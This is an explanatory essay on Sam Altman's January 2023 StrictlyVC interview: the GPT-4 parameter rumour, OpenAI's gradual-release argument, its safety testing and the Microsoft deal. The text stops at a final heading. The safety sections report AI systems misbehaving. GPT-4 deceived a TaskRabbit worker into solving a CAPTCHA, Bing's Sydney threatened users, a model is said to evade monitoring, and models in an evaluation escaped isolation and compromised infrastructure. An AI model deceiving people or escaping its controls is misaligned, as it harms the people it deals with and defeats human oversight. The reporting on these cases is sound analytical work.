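# Connie Loizos's January 2023 interview with Sam Altman: GPT-4 hype and OpenAI's release strategy

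## The interview and the rumours about GPT-4

On 12 January 2023 the journalist Connie Loizos interviewed Sam Altman, chief executive of the artificial intelligence company OpenAI, in front of an audience in San Francisco. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT six weeks earlier. Altman talked about the company's next model, GPT-4, about why OpenAI releases its systems in small steps, about Microsoft and Google, and about how ChatGPT would affect schools.

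Loizos has covered startups since 1996. In 2013 she founded StrictlyVC, a newsletter about venture capital, which she ran alone while working as an editor at the technology news site TechCrunch. Yahoo, which then owned TechCrunch, bought StrictlyVC in August 2023, when the newsletter had 60,000 subscribers, a podcast and a series of events, according to Axios' *TechCrunch acquires StrictlyVC, appoints Connie Loizos to lead* (2023). Altman appeared for an hour at one of those events, *StrictlyVC INSIDER "Ringing in 2023" Evening*. StrictlyVC posted the recording the following week in two parts, the first largely about his other investments and the second about AI. Loizos also wrote up the conversation for TechCrunch on 17 January.

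Loizos had also interviewed Altman for StrictlyVC shortly before OpenAI's 2019 partnership with Microsoft. He said then that OpenAI had made a "soft promise" to its investors to build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn them a return, and people laughed. When Loizos reminded him of this in January 2023, he answered that something like it had happened. He said OpenAI had built a model it did not know how to make money from and offered it through an API, a paid connection that lets other companies' software use the model, and outsiders had then worked out what it was good for.

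ChatGPT ran at its launch on GPT-3.5, a language model, which is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. GPT-3.5 was a refinement of GPT-3, which came out in 2020. OpenAI had not yet announced the next model, GPT-4, at the time of the interview. A model's parameters are the numbers inside it that are adjusted during training, and GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system at least as able as people across most kinds of intellectual work, and OpenAI's stated purpose is to build one.

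### A number from a chip company

By January 2023 many people believed that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters. The figure goes back to Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the AI chip company Cerebras. Knight (2021) quoted him in the Wired article *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*, published that August: "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters." Feldman added that it would not be ready for several years.

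Feldman had a product to sell. In the same month, Cerebras (2021) announced technology that would let a single machine support models of more than 120 trillion parameters. It advertised this as "brain-scale", reasoning that a human brain has about 100 trillion synapses and that a parameter is equivalent to a synapse. An OpenAI plan to build a model of that size would have been good publicity. It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI gave Feldman the number or whether he inferred it from a vague conversation and rounded it to suit his product. The comparison with the brain also helped the rumour, because a model with as many parameters as a brain has synapses sounds like a model with a human mind.

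Alberto Romero, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, spread the number to a larger audience and later apologised for it. In the newsletter's *GPT-4*, he recounts reading the Wired piece, thinking it "a banger" and publishing an article in September 2021 whose headline gave GPT-4 100 trillion parameters, 500 times the size of GPT-3. He had no way to check the claim. His headline dropped Feldman's "about", and his text changed "several years" to "a few years". The article drew 100,000 views, mostly through Google, when Wired was the only other source.

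Altman denied the figure almost at once, but not in public. That September he took questions at an online meetup of about 250 people, most of them from LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. Someone asked him about Feldman's remark, and he contradicted it. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that he later had a summary of the session removed. Because Altman had asked the audience to keep the talk to themselves, Romero held back his correction until April 2022. It reached about 200,000 readers, twice as many as the original.

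When ChatGPT became popular, people on Twitter and LinkedIn began posting charts in which a small dot stood for GPT-3 and an enormous circle for GPT-4. Two of these images had about five million views in total by the time Romero wrote his apology. Simon Høiberg posted a version on 11 January, the day before the interview, and promised that GPT-4 would make ChatGPT "look like a toy". Romero had expected readers to trace the claim back to his article and find the disclaimer there, but few did, or perhaps they saw it and still preferred the old number.

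### Why the count is a poor measure

The charts would have misled people even if their parameter count for GPT-4 had been correct. A parameter count is the number of values that training can adjust. How well training adjusts them depends on the amount and quality of the text and on how much computation the developer uses. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, showed this in 2022 with Chinchilla. The 70-billion-parameter model outperformed DeepMind's own 280-billion-parameter Gopher with about the same computation because DeepMind trained it on more than four times as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors* cited Chinchilla as an argument against the charts, and noted that Altman had hinted in 2021 that GPT-4 would differ from GPT-3 more in efficiency and data quality than in size.

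The rumour that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters looks odd once you estimate the computation needed to train such a model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, therefore took about 3 × 10²³ operations. A model of 100 trillion parameters trained on the same text would need 1.8 × 10²⁶. That is almost nine times the estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ that the independent researcher Andy Matuschak lists for the real GPT-4 (Matuschak (2023), in *GPT-4*), and the model would still have had too little text for its size. At Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, training would take 1.2 × 10³⁰ operations, which is more than 50,000 times the estimate for GPT-4 and more than anyone could have carried out in 2022.

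### "Begging to be disappointed"

Loizos told Altman she had seen the chart comparing GPT-3.5 with what people expected of GPT-4, and asked whether it was accurate. "Complete bullshit," he said. "No." The clip in the video commentary *GPT 4 – hype vs reality* includes the whole reply, but the automated transcript in Hello AI Forum's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview* has only the "No".

Loizos said the image had been a little scary. Altman called the rumour mill ridiculous, said he did not know where it all came from, and complained that it had been this loud for six months. He then made a remark that was widely quoted: "People are begging to be disappointed, and they will be." He explained that OpenAI did not have "an actual AGI", which was more or less what people expected of it. The edited *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety* gives his conclusion as "we're going to disappoint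 those people".

By "those people," Altman meant the people who expected AGI. He argued that the public expected AGI and OpenAI didn't have it, so those people would be disappointed. That would have been true whether GPT-4 was barely better than GPT-3.5 or far better. Altman knew roughly how good GPT-4 was, since OpenAI had finished the main training months before, but he didn't reveal this.

The premise that the public expected AGI is weak. Some people did talk as if GPT-4 would be a mind on the scale of a human's, and the brain comparison encouraged them. But Høiberg promised in his post something "mindblowing" that would dwarf ChatGPT, which is much less than AGI. That was probably the more common expectation. Altman responded to the most extravagant version of the hype and neither confirmed nor denied this more modest one.

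Most of this did not reach readers. The Verge's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4* mentioned the disappointment in its headline without the condition, then included the remark about AGI in the body and explained the term. The Decoder also reported the disappointment and the AGI remark together. Futurism quoted the remark too, but only after saying that Altman was warning that GPT-4 "could end up being a huge letdown". Tech Monitor changed the cause of the disappointment, reporting that people would feel let down because the model would not have 100 trillion parameters. The Hindu described the chart as a comparison of training data, confusing the data a model learns from with its parameters.

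The worst version came from Love (2023), who listed The Verge among his sources. He wrote in *Altman says people are expecting too much from GPT-4* that Altman had said GPT-4 would be no significant leap in capability over GPT-3. Altman did not say this in the interview, but the mistake is easy to understand, because without the condition, "they will be disappointed" sounds like an insider's verdict on an unreleased product.

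Later in the session, Altman said he had expected ChatGPT to get about a tenth of the hype and a tenth of the users it did. Its reception puzzled him because the underlying model had been available through the API for about ten months, and he told Loizos he wanted to work out why he had been "miscalibrated". This admission is relevant to his forecast of the public's reaction to GPT-4, since he had just misjudged its reaction to ChatGPT by a factor of ten.

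He also gave a reason to distrust first impressions of systems like ChatGPT, which he called "impressive, but not robust". He said a first demonstration looks ready for use, but by the hundredth try the user has seen the weaknesses. He thought critics who dismissed the technology for those weaknesses were equally wrong, since the weaknesses would shrink. His remark about robustness is a more useful prediction than the one about disappointment because it implies something specific, that people will admire GPT-4 at first and think less of it as they use it.

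### How people received GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The company said the model scored in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, the American qualifying exam for lawyers, while GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%. GPT-4 also reached the 88th percentile or higher on the law school admission test and on the maths and reading sections of the SAT. Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, reported these results along with OpenAI's concession that the difference from GPT-3.5 could be subtle in casual conversation and became apparent once a task was complex enough.

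The exam results should be treated with some caution. Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says…*, wrote a day after the launch that machine learning experts were already asking whether the results were less impressive than they seemed. He also noted that GPT-4 got top marks in many Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take for university credit, but did poorly in both English ones. A percentile also depends on who else sat the exam. But a jump from near the bottom of the field to near the top would still be large after a fair amount of correction, and it rules out the interpretation that Altman had been quietly signalling that GPT-4 was a failure.

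Reactions to GPT-4 ranged from awe to mild disappointment. Matuschak called it "astonishing" and, with qualifications, a "weak, amnesiac" AGI that could match or beat a typical well-educated teenager on almost any short intellectual task. In Matuschak's view, then, OpenAI had partly met the expectation that Altman had said it would fail to meet. Analytics India Magazine judged that no better model existed but asked users to drop their preconceived notions, which suggests that some had been disappointed. GPT-4 lacked the video features that some people had hoped for. OpenAI also kept the parameter count secret, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Kahn that the main reason was competition.

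On launch day Altman tweeted that GPT-4 was "still flawed, still limited" and that it seemed more impressive on first use than after more time with it. He had made the same point about robustness in January. The hosts of Kara Swisher's podcast agreed, according to Podchaser's transcript of the episode, and one of them thought the gap between first use and later use was "part of the problem".

The prediction literally came true, as it was almost bound to, because nobody who was waiting for a full AGI got one in March 2023. But it was wrong as a forecast of the general mood, which is how the headlines presented it.

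### Candour or management

Altman may have been describing the technology, or he may have been lowering expectations so that GPT-4 could meet them. Within days, Futurism wondered whether he was "shrewdly" playing expectations down. When GPT-4 launched, Guzman wrote that Altman had "set the bar low".

The main reason to think Altman was being candid is that he was consistent. In December 2022, when he had every commercial reason to enjoy ChatGPT's success, he tweeted that the chatbot had severe limits and that the few things it did well gave "a misleading impression of greatness", and told people not to rely on it for anything important, as VentureBeat reported. He gave the same assessment in January and March, each time about a product OpenAI was offering or about to offer. He was also right, since GPT-4 continued to invent facts and OpenAI itself told users to take great care.

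However, Altman could have challenged the largest rumour sooner. He told Loizos that he had no idea where the rumours came from, yet in 2021 he had answered a question about the remark that started that one. A statement on the record then might have stopped it. He may have meant only the gossip since the summer, and companies have ordinary reasons to keep quiet about unreleased work. Still, OpenAI left the rumour alone while it brought free publicity, and Altman attacked it publicly two months before the launch, when it had become a liability. Swisher's hosts also remembered him telling ChatGPT's early critics to wait for the next version, which raises expectations of GPT-4.

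The two readings are compatible. Altman probably believed his January answer and also knew how it would benefit him. His later remarks fit that account. Fortune (2023) reported that in June 2023 he called AI "wildly overhyped in the short term" but insisted that the public undervalued it over the long run. *Sam Altman is over GPT-4* (Morris, 2024) reported that in March 2024 he said GPT-4 "kind of sucks" compared with where OpenAI needed to get to, a criticism that also promoted the next model. Romero was more critical of Altman in The Algorithmic Bridge, noting that he had described the coming GPT-5 both as "okay" and as much smarter than its predecessors. Romero wrote that Altman was swinging public sentiment while he managed his business.

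The StrictlyVC exchange nearly repeated itself in January 2025, when rumours spread that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI. Altman posted that the company had not built it and would not deploy it the next month, and he asked followers to cut their expectations "100x". This time, some of the hype came from OpenAI itself. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*, traced part of it to teasers from the company's employees, and Altman had written on his blog that month that he was confident OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

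GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, and this time disappointment was widespread. According to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, the model was clearly better than OpenAI's earlier ones at coding and creative writing. Users revolted anyway, partly because OpenAI had withdrawn older models they liked. Altman conceded that the company had "totally screwed up" the launch (Roytburg (2025), *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). It seems that how much a model improves on the last one is a poor guide to whether people will be disappointed by it. Altman's sentence from 2023 describes GPT-5's first week better than GPT-4's, though the reasons had nothing to do with AGI.

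By September 2026 Altman had stopped asking people to expect less. He told the news site Axios that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody" and that AI was becoming superhuman in many capabilities. Four days later he told the same reporter that there had never been a better time to start a company, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave anyone "genius-level employees". The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* described this as a company managing two audiences, one that wants reassurance about safety and one that wants to hear about the benefits, rather than as hypocrisy. Altman still pairs a caution with a promise, as he did in 2023, but he used to warn that the models were weaker than they looked and now warns about how strong they are. He also could no longer counter a rumour just by saying that OpenAI has no AGI, because Jensen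 Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, had responded to Astra by declaring that AGI had arrived.

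## Gradual release as a safety argument

Before Loizos brought up the GPT-4 chart, Altman told her why OpenAI releases weak models early. The company believed the most responsible way to put AI into society was "very gradually", so that people, institutions and policymakers could get a sense of what it can and can't do. The alternative he described was to "drop a super powerful AGI in the world all at once". OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment.

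Altman made the case in pieces, across several answers. Put together, it rests on five claims:

1. Society adapts to a technology only by using it.
2. The stakes are low while the systems are weak, so early mistakes are cheap.
3. Other companies will build the same thing within a few years anyway.
4. People can absorb the change if it comes in small steps.
5. The developer will hold back any system that is not ready.

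The claim about other companies matters most, because if OpenAI had been the only company able to build these systems, it could have addressed any worry about society's readiness by waiting.

Altman cited COVID as evidence that society can adapt, saying he had learned from it that people adjust to massive changes faster than he would have thought. This is a strange example because the pandemic came suddenly, with no milder version first, so if people coped well, small steps matter less than he was claiming. Altman seems to have noticed this, because he immediately added that "more gradual is better" anyway, given the size of the economic effects he expected. It is also doubtful how well people coped, since millions died, even though offices moved online within weeks.

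Loizos also asked whether there were enough guardrails. Hello AI Forum's automated transcript has the reply "It seems like it", which the edited version leaves out. The automated transcript doesn't identify speakers, but the reply is probably Altman's. He then listed OpenAI's checks. Staff try to break the models and study their effects. Outside auditors examine the models, as do red-teamers, who deliberately try to make a model misbehave to find its faults before release. OpenAI also works with other labs and has safety organisations look at its systems. Altman didn't say what results from these checks would stop a release.

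Shortly afterwards he said that OpenAI would release technology "much more slowly than people would like". This is compatible with starting now, because starting now is about when the public first encounters a kind of system, and the slowness is about how long OpenAI holds each finished model before releasing it. If it holds every model for seven months, the public gets the same models in the same order and in steps of the same size, seven months later. The size of the steps depends on how often the company releases models. The drawback of waiting is that people are always getting used to a system weaker than the one the company already has.

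### From August 2022 to March 2023

GPT-4 is a good test of this argument, because OpenAI had already trained it when Altman spoke. The testing dates below come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report that accompanied the model.

| Date | Event | Distance from the interview |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | OpenAI finishes training GPT-4 and begins recruiting outside testers | about 5 months before |
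| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5 | 43 days before |
| 12 January 2023 | Loizos interviews Altman | – |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft opens a preview of its Bing chatbot, which runs on GPT-4 | 26 days after |
| 10 March 2023 | OpenAI runs internal red-teaming on the launch version | 57 days after |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI launches GPT-4 | 61 days after |

When Loizos asked whether GPT-4 would come out in the first quarter or the first half of the year, Altman replied that it would come out when OpenAI was confident it could release it "safely and responsibly". OpenAI released it in the first quarter, after holding it for about seven months. Only two of those months came after the January interview, in which Altman had talked about slowness.

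During that time, more than 50 outside experts, in fields from chemistry to disinformation, probed early versions, and OpenAI used their findings to train the model to refuse dangerous requests more often. According to OpenAI's launch post, *GPT 4*, the finished model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. It followed company policy on sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice, 29% more often, and it scored 40% higher on internal tests of factual accuracy. These are all comparisons with an older model on OpenAI's own tests, so they show that GPT-4 was safer than GPT-3.5 but not whether it was safe enough. OpenAI conceded that jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's restrictions, still worked.

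The outside checks were less thorough than Altman's list suggests. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and gather resources on its own, and found it ineffective at this. But ARC did not have access to the version OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, and it could not train the model further to see what abilities that would bring out. In one test, the model got a worker from the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, by claiming to have a vision impairment. FAS's *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up* reported that ARC called its own testing "insufficient for many reasons" and that another tester, Aviv Ovadya, concluded that red-teaming alone was not enough.

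Some of the public was using GPT-4 through Microsoft's Bing chatbot before OpenAI had finished testing the model. Microsoft did not confirm until 14 March that the chatbot had run on GPT-4 since its preview began. In the first days of the preview, the chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened users and insisted that the year was 2022. In a long conversation with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, it said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. On 17 February Microsoft limited each conversation to five exchanges, and the worst of these responses stopped.

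The preview supports Altman's claim that early mistakes do little harm. Users found the faults in public, the damage was mostly embarrassment, and Microsoft had a crude fix in place within ten days. But the preview counts strongly against his claim that OpenAI holds back what isn't ready. Either OpenAI was already confident in GPT-4 on 7 February and was wrong about how it would behave in Bing, or Microsoft, its largest partner, released the model before OpenAI was confident in it. Microsoft had adapted the model for search, so OpenAI doesn't bear all the blame for Sydney. However, Altman's promise covered only OpenAI's own releases, so it didn't cover Microsoft's release of the model to the public.

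### Does early release speed up the race?

Altman talked about other companies' progress as if it would happen whatever OpenAI did. But a release can speed up that progress, and OpenAI studied this possibility. The GPT-4 system card uses the term "acceleration risk" for a race between developers that lowers safety standards, spreads bad norms and brings powerful AI sooner. It gives this risk as one reason OpenAI spent six months on safety work before the launch.

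OpenAI also recruited forecasters with good track records and asked them how the timing, publicity and commercial terms of the GPT-4 launch would affect acceleration. They predicted that a further six-month delay and a quieter launch than GPT-3's would each reduce it. OpenAI launched in March 2023 instead of waiting until September, and its discussion of acceleration gave no reason for this. It also gave no figure for how much the delay would have helped, so it's hard to know how much safer waiting would have been. OpenAI added that recent launches, presumably meaning ChatGPT's, had shown that keeping quiet has limited effect when anyone can easily try a new ability.

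*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 paper from CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, makes the case against ChatGPT's release more directly. The paper is about costly signals, which are statements or actions that others can believe because the sender would lose something by going back on them. One of its examples is Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, which had a chatbot called Claude before ChatGPT appeared and delayed releasing it until another company had released something similar. Anthropic gave up revenue by waiting, which made its talk of safety more credible. A passage quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* credits Anthropic with avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to spur. The paper counts the GPT-4 system card as a signal of OpenAI's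 commitment to safety, but says ChatGPT had already overshadowed it by pushing competitors to rush or bypass their own reviews.

Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, sat on OpenAI's board, and Altman confronted her about it. The dispute contributed to the board's decision to dismiss him in November 2023. He returned within five days, and she lost her seat.

The comparison with Anthropic also supports Altman's case a little. Anthropic held Claude back only until another company released a chatbot, and then it released Claude too. One company's restraint can delay chatbots only until a rival releases one. That gave OpenAI good reason to expect chatbots to come out soon, but it doesn't follow that OpenAI had to go first.

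Readers on LessWrong raised similar objections under the *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*. One found it strange that Altman talked as if OpenAI could wait to release products until society was ready, since market pressure would soon make that very hard. The same reader couldn't see how this fit with his hope for competition until AGI. Another argued that the hype came from the way OpenAI had released ChatGPT, free to anyone and at the company's own expense. That commenter thought OpenAI clearly hadn't worried much about creating hype, though it wasn't obvious that it had set out to do so.

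A third was puzzled by Altman's remark near the end of the session that the safest world was one in which AGI comes soon and then improves slowly. Altman explained his reasoning six weeks after the interview in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a post on OpenAI's website. He argued that if AGI comes late, the world will have built up a large stock of computing power, which the first AGI could use to improve very quickly. If it comes early, there is less spare hardware, so it improves more slowly. He also thought developers could coordinate more easily on a short timeline.

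On this view, some acceleration now is acceptable because it makes later progress more gradual. The weak point is that if ChatGPT's success draws billions of dollars into chips and data centres, computing power will grow faster than it otherwise would have, making gradual progress less likely. The post did list "accelerating an unsafe race" among the downsides of deployment. In it, OpenAI promised to change its plans significantly if the downsides came to outweigh the benefits, but set no test for when that would be.

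### Small steps and large effects

Altman's surprise at the reaction to ChatGPT complicates the claim that people can absorb small steps. He told Loizos that the step from GPT-3 to ChatGPT "should have been predictable", and technically it was small, since OpenAI put a free chat window on a model that outside developers already had. The public reaction still went far beyond what he expected. Society has to absorb the effects of a release, and these can be very large even when the gain in capability is small.

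Altman was also puzzled that no outside developer had built such a chatbot first, since OpenAI had kept urging people to. One LessWrong commenter said that OpenAI had for a long time disallowed most of the interesting uses of chatbots. If that is right, OpenAI had blocked some of the smaller steps that would have made ChatGPT's arrival less abrupt.

OpenAI was much better at predicting how its models would perform than how the public would respond to them. Before GPT-4 finished training, the company accurately forecast the model's final error at predicting text by extrapolating from models trained with a ten-thousandth of the computation. It admitted that some abilities were still hard to forecast, and it had no comparable method for predicting social effects.

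In the longer term, progress itself may not stay gradual. Some of the LessWrong commenters expected a sharp jump once a system becomes truly general. Another thought AI would get better at research bit by bit, and guessed that two to eight years would pass between AI that substantially speeds up research and a civilisation able to capture most of a star's energy, though he considered anything from two months to 20 years plausible. If it took only two months, nobody could release AI gradually enough to matter.

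In March 2025, OpenAI sided with the gradualists in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company wrote that it had once pictured AGI as a single sudden moment, and so had treated weak models with outsized caution, as when it initially withheld GPT-2 in 2019. It now expected a continuous series of systems, and thought the best way to make the next one safe was to learn from the current one. This is a reasonable reply if the lessons carry over, but a lesson about rude chatbots may be of little use for a model that can break into computer networks.

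### Holding back

Altman's promise to hold back technology "for much longer than people would like" looked weaker each year. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the main safety tests for GPT-4o, its flagship model, into a single week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers who had once had months now had days. OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the process more efficient, which is plausible for tests that a machine can run. But someone who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities had come to light only two months into testing, too late for a one-week test to find them.

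By then OpenAI had written rules for when to delay a release. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches the higher "Critical" level must have safeguards even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can reject, and a board committee oversees the decisions. These rules are far more specific than anything Altman offered in 2023. They also let OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and stays stricter than the rival.

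The hardest test of the rules came in 2026 with Astra. On 18 August OpenAI said it had stopped part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. Toner called the pause a positive sign and argued that what matters is whether labs give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), there was no assurance that they would, and several of OpenAI's safety leaders had recently left.

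On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, making it the company's first model to reach that level. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it two days later, with stronger safeguards. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that the model was also better at avoiding monitoring. Altman had justified early release by saying the stakes were "still relatively low". That is no longer true, however good the safeguards are, so the same reasoning now favours longer waits.

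OpenAI no longer sets the pace of its releases entirely on its own. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* that the US government asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns. Outsiders can't easily judge how well this works. CSET's *How did the government decide OpenAI’s frontier model was safe to release?* (2026), a notice of a TechCrunch article from that July, describes a lack of transparency in how officials evaluate and approve new models.

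### Models the public never sees

Altman treats release as the moment when AI starts to affect the world, which was close to true in 2023. Since then, the leading companies have begun to keep their strongest models from the general public. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), which summarises a TIME article from April 2026, gives GPT-Rosalind and Anthropic's Claude Mythos as examples of restricted models, with cybersecurity and biological research as the main worries. Holding such models back fits Altman's promise. It also means that most people use systems well behind the best ones, so if society adapts to a technology only by using it, it isn't adapting to the strongest models.

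A model can also do damage before its release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got past their isolation controls and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Slower release would not have prevented this, because OpenAI had not yet released the models.

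OpenAI now places checks earlier. On 18 November 2026 it published OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and the review covers both the model and the safeguards around it. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), summarised what each stage involves:

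- During research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust training alone to prevent harm.
- In internal deployment, staff use the model for real work, and it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk and tests the model's behaviour first.
- Before external deployment come wider safety tests, a published system card and, for the most capable models, testing by outsiders. After release OpenAI also looks for misuse across accounts.

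If the evidence falls short, OpenAI can pause training or withhold the model. It had already stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During that pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the trial-and-error stage of training. In 2023 Altman had spoken only of being confident before release.

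OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its 2026 document on American and European legal requirements, still covers internal models only in some cases, though it applies to models the company has deployed externally. Outside scrutiny has improved more clearly since ARC had to work without the final version of GPT-4. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

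## Microsoft, Google and competition

Altman told Loizos that Microsoft was the only technology company he would be excited to partner with so deeply, and called it "very values aligned". He said Microsoft was good at building very large supercomputers and putting technology into products, and OpenAI was good at research. He added that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, understood the stakes of AGI and why OpenAI needed "all the weirdness" in its structure and in its agreement with Microsoft.

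Altman had reason to be polite, since he was probably in the last stages of negotiating a new agreement with Microsoft. Eleven days after the interview, the companies announced the agreement and a further investment, which came to $10 billion. When Loizos asked whether OpenAI's technology was going into Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and into Office, he replied that she knew he couldn't comment, and asked why she would ask a question she knew he wouldn't answer. By the time Loizos (2023) published *That Microsoft deal isn’t exclusive, video is coming, and more from OpenAI*, five days after the interview, Microsoft had confirmed that it planned to put tools like ChatGPT into all its products. It released the Bing preview in February.

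Altman was more forthcoming about what OpenAI could do under its pact with Microsoft. When Loizos asked whether the pact stopped OpenAI from building software and services, he said no, pointed to ChatGPT and promised "lots more cool stuff". He also said OpenAI could take other partners.

### Was the deal exclusive?

In her headline, Loizos summed up these answers by saying the deal "isn't exclusive". Altman hadn't used the word "exclusive", which could mean at least four things here. Microsoft might be the only company allowed to host OpenAI's models in its data centres, the only one with a licence to run and adapt them without going through OpenAI, or the only one allowed to sell other businesses access to them. Or OpenAI might have to leave finished products, such as chatbots, to Microsoft.

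Microsoft and OpenAI announced only some of the terms of their partnership. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) later examined the contracts and the companies' internal documents. Its redacted account, *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), discloses many of the others.

| Agreement | Cloud hosting | Licence to the models | Selling access | Building products |
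|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 investment | Microsoft only | No exclusive licence announced | Microsoft only, by contract | Microsoft only, by contract |
| September 2020 GPT-3 licence | Microsoft only | Exclusive, in Microsoft's words | Both companies | Both companies |
| January 2023 extension | Microsoft only | Exclusive, apart from rights OpenAI kept | Both, with restrictions | Both, with restrictions |
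| October 2025 restructuring | Microsoft only for the API | Exclusive until AGI | Both, with OpenAI's API mostly tied to Microsoft's cloud | Both, and OpenAI may develop some products with others |
| April 2026 amendment | Microsoft first, then any cloud | Non-exclusive, to 2032 | Both, on any cloud | Both, on any cloud |

OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would be its exclusive cloud provider but only its "preferred partner" for commercialising its technology, and Microsoft (2019) also used "preferred". According to the CMA, the 2019 contract went further and made Microsoft solely responsible for commercialising whatever came out of the partnership. OpenAI may not have minded, because it thought that building a product "would mean changing our focus". Within a year, however, it launched its API, in June 2020, while the 2019 contract still applied. Microsoft presumably agreed to this,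 since the contract gave OpenAI some commercial rights only in 2021.

The companies also described the GPT-3 licence differently. Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" the model. On the same day, OpenAI (2020) wrote that it had agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in its own products, left out the word "exclusive", and stressed that API customers would notice no change. Both accounts can be true, because Microsoft got the model itself while everyone else could use it only through the API.

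The January 2023 extension kept this split. Microsoft (2023) said each company could "independently commercialize" the results, while OpenAI (2023) confirmed that Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, would "remain" the exclusive provider for all its research, products and API traffic. Neither announcement mentioned Microsoft's exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, which the CMA found in the contract, with exceptions for OpenAI itself and for AGI. Nadella described what the licence allowed in an interview in November 2023, during the week of Altman's dismissal. He said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation". The interview is quoted in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report by the FTC, the American competition regulator.

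In January 2023, Loizos's headline claim that the Microsoft deal wasn't exclusive was true of selling access and building products, but false of hosting and the licence. Her article was mostly about products, where she was right. The Decoder's *Microsoft not to get exclusive rights to OpenAIs models* applied the claim to rights to the models, where it was wrong.

Altman's answer about other partners was also more optimistic than what happened in practice. In the first half of 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with one of Microsoft's products. The collaboration fell through, and the company built its product on OpenAI's API without OpenAI's help. The CMA also found that Microsoft's control of computing power had limited OpenAI's ability to work with companies that used other clouds, so exclusive hosting restricted partnerships even though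 the contract allowed them.

Apple fared better when it approached OpenAI about putting ChatGPT features into its devices, and Microsoft seems to have been content with the resulting deal. The CMA's account of this approach cites an internal OpenAI document dated 6 January 2023, so Altman may already have had Apple in mind when he told Loizos that other partnerships were possible.

The CMA concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. In the CMA's view, Microsoft used that influence to align OpenAI's plans with its own commercial aims. Altman had described the companies' alignment more favourably. OpenAI resisted when it could, and in August 2023 it launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which Microsoft told the regulator was aimed directly at Microsoft's existing business customers. The launch ended the division of labour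 Altman had described about seven months earlier, in which OpenAI did the research and Microsoft made the products.

### How the exclusivity ended

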